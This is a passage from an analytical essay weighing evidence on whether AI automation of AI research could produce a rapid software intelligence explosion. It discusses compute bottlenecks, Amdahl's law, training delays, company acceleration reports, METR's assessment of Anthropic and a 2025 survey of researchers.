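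However, a limit on the speed-up may still leave room for a rapid takeoff. Tom Davidson works through a case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which σ is about 0.83, so that researchers and computing power are complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that pace, a decade of progress takes four months. If researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, the highest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)):

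| σ | Highest speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

So how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. Taken literally, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies a barrier to a software-driven takeoff, but a value of 0.8 or 0.9 probably would not.

Researchers could also get more out of small experiments. If a test using a thousandth of the compute predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests in place of each full-size one. A fixed gain of this kind wouldn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model. But if AI kept getting better at making such predictions, researchers could keep running more useful experiments on the same chips. They can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and nobody knows how much further they can take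 this.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, discusses a reason for pessimism, which is that better algorithms may depend on a growing supply of chips. One study estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm doesn't help until someone has enough chips to exploit it, so progress stops soon after the supply of chips stops growing. But the pattern may exist only because companies asked researchers to look for algorithms that work at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for other kinds of improvement.

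Limits on data depend more on the field. The forecast shortage of training text matters less where AI can check its own work, as it often can in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies seem able to gain from better text filtering only once, but that AI may be able to help produce data for the later stages of training.

### The tasks that are left over

If people must still do part of the work, that part limits everything else. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs on better hardware. Let p be the share of the work that can be sped up and s the factor by which it speeds up. The whole process then goes faster by

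1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work (p = 0.9) is done ten times as fast, the whole is done 5.3 times as fast, and speeding up that 90% a hundredfold raises the overall figure to 9.2. The overall speed-up stays below ten however large s is, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before.

Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that can be sped up, as fixed, which is reasonable for a computer program. In AI research p can rise, because each new model may take over tasks that the last one couldn't do. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Companies can also reorganise their work to need the slow step less often. But the last tasks left may be the hardest to automate, and the amount of work in them can grow. If people have to judge every promising result, and AI produces ten times as many, the judging takes ten times as long.

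Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on this question, from an economic model in which automating both software and hardware research can set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. They say data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress. Debugging is one current weakness, as GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

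A similar limit can apply to the algorithms themselves. Suppose AI can improve the part of a model that accounts for half its running cost, but not the rest. Even if AI made that part free, the model would still cost half as much to run as before, and AI couldn't reduce the cost any further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can test a change cheaply, as when it makes existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of neural network. Early acceleration on the easy parts is therefore weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems.

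### Steps that take time

Training seems to be the longest unavoidable wait, and can take three months or more for a leading model. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much this wait would limit progress.

If research and training each take three months, instant research would only halve the time between models. But if a takeoff needed six generations of models, the training runs would take a year and a half, so the takeoff would still be rapid. Companies can also keep improving a model after the first stage of training instead of training a new one from scratch.

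Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* anticipates delays from experiments and training, and responds that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. That is a good response, but companies can't use the same gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. An algorithm that is three times as efficient can shorten a three-month run to one month or produce a better model in three months, so shortening the run means a smaller improvement from each model to the next.

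### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms has corresponded to a gain of about 4.5 points. They also assume, from rough figures, that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. On those assumptions, the feedback sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles the company's research effort, or roughly 15% per point.

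They put the actual figure at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models' scores rose by 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the acceleration fades. Naam thought the feedback was 5 to 10 times too weak, a much larger shortfall than this one.

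They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was only twofold, each point was worth about 4%. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's poor record at answering such questions accurately.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. When the first of these coding agents came out, in early 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers faster. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues agree that it hasn't passed yet, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

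### What the companies report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did that share of the work with only high-level human supervision. The company used its own models to judge how much of the work qualified. If AI sped up only that 26%, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times. The true limit is higher because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

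OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is evidence that researchers find the agents useful. But the success rates don't show how long people spent sorting the good results from the bad.

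Google DeepMind's results are the best evidence on the other side. Decrypt reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its AI's ability had risen steadily on an internal measure, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was ahead of the trend, but the company attributed this to computing power and investment in its organisation.

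In late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported. His statement and the October finding could both be true if AI's help has offset a slowdown elsewhere, or if the effect is very recent. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression. The finding also fits Narayanan's point that automating tasks needn't speed up the whole process.

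### METR at Anthropic

The only outside study of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and this finding has influenced many forecasts.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff and computing power. The team compared the period since October 2025 with the nineteen months before it. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

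When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic said it had redacted most of METR's best evidence to keep information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publication might not have settled the question. But outsiders can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

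Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. METR is confident that the explanation isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into the models themselves. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing power for experiments may explain the acceleration. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to keep up, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%.

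Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. His argument assumes that Anthropic added research computing power in proportion to AI's help, which it had a strong incentive to do. Only the acceleration that would have happened without the extra chips counts toward a software-driven explosion, although one could argue that AI deserves some credit for the chips because its help made them worth buying.

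The study also bears on a warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which it would reach if overall progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI was a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has. She works at METR but wasn't part of the study and saw only the public version. METR was more cautious about the models that Anthropic had in July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

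Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling of the pace isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound. The pace could keep rising if each model keeps adding more than 15% to research effort per index point, but it will level off if the gains came from a temporary burst of progress on tasks that are easy to test.

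METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as a major reason to expect AI to take over its own development soon. The study was a better search for barriers than most because METR could examine internal data and talk to the people doing the work. But METR's access was restricted, and people were still leading most of Anthropic's research. A bottleneck that appears only when AI does nearly all of the research would have been very hard to find in October.

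### What researchers expected in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, held in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Besides the shortage of computing power, researchers named data as a limit in five interviews.

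Fifteen of them separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought telling good ideas from bad ones was the harder part. A student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. One former company researcher said that insiders had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to sound confident to investors. Academics have incentives too, and some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. The split is therefore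 poor evidence for either view. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

The interviewers asked people what would change their minds. Several wanted to see AI handle longer tasks, and one named 40 hours as an important threshold. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could beat researchers who were given up to 40 hours on some problems with clear scores. A student set a harder test, in which AI proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a large model. Lambert's argument that a takeoff needs new approaches would be much weaker if AI passed this test repeatedly.

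### Which bottlenecks people foresaw

Most of these bottlenecks appeared on older lists of obstacles. Chalmers discussed diminishing returns in 2010, and Sandberg listed hardware and experiments in 2011. Measurement has mostly added estimates of how large the bottlenecks are, which the lists lacked.

People discovered other problems only by taking measurements. Early coding agents did well on benchmarks, but an influential 2025 study found that AI made engineers less productive. OpenAI's figures show that agents can be more than three times as successful at one kind of research work as at another. Measurements also revealed the difference between algorithmic progress at small and large scales. Good's correspondent Fairthorne had warned in the 1960s that small networks might be misleading about large ones, though he couldn't have known by how much.

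The lists have a fairly good record, which is some evidence against the idea that AI research is full of bottlenecks nobody could have named. But the record covers only a period when people still ran the research.

### Observations that would move each side

Some results over the next year or two should change people's minds:

| What to measure | Result that favours a rapid takeoff | Result that favours a barrier |
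|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while research computing power stays level | It keeps rising as models improve | It stops rising |
| Small experiments | AI gets steadily better at predicting full-size results from them | Methods that work at small scale keep failing at full size |
| Research effort gained per index point | Above 15% for several models in a row | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Work that only people can do | Keeps shrinking | Stays at a tenth or more for years |
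| Time between major models | Falls well below three months without smaller gains | Stays the same although research is faster |
| Acceleration at other companies | They also double their pace | Only Anthropic's own index shows it |

No single row would be decisive. For example, the pace might stop rising because a company chose to slow down, and the gain per point might jump for one model and then fall back.

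The companies could provide much of this evidence without revealing how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. The best test of the computing bottleneck would be to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If they said 10%, 10% and 80%, the two inputs would look like strong complements, and a million automated researchers would be far less useful without more chips than they sound.
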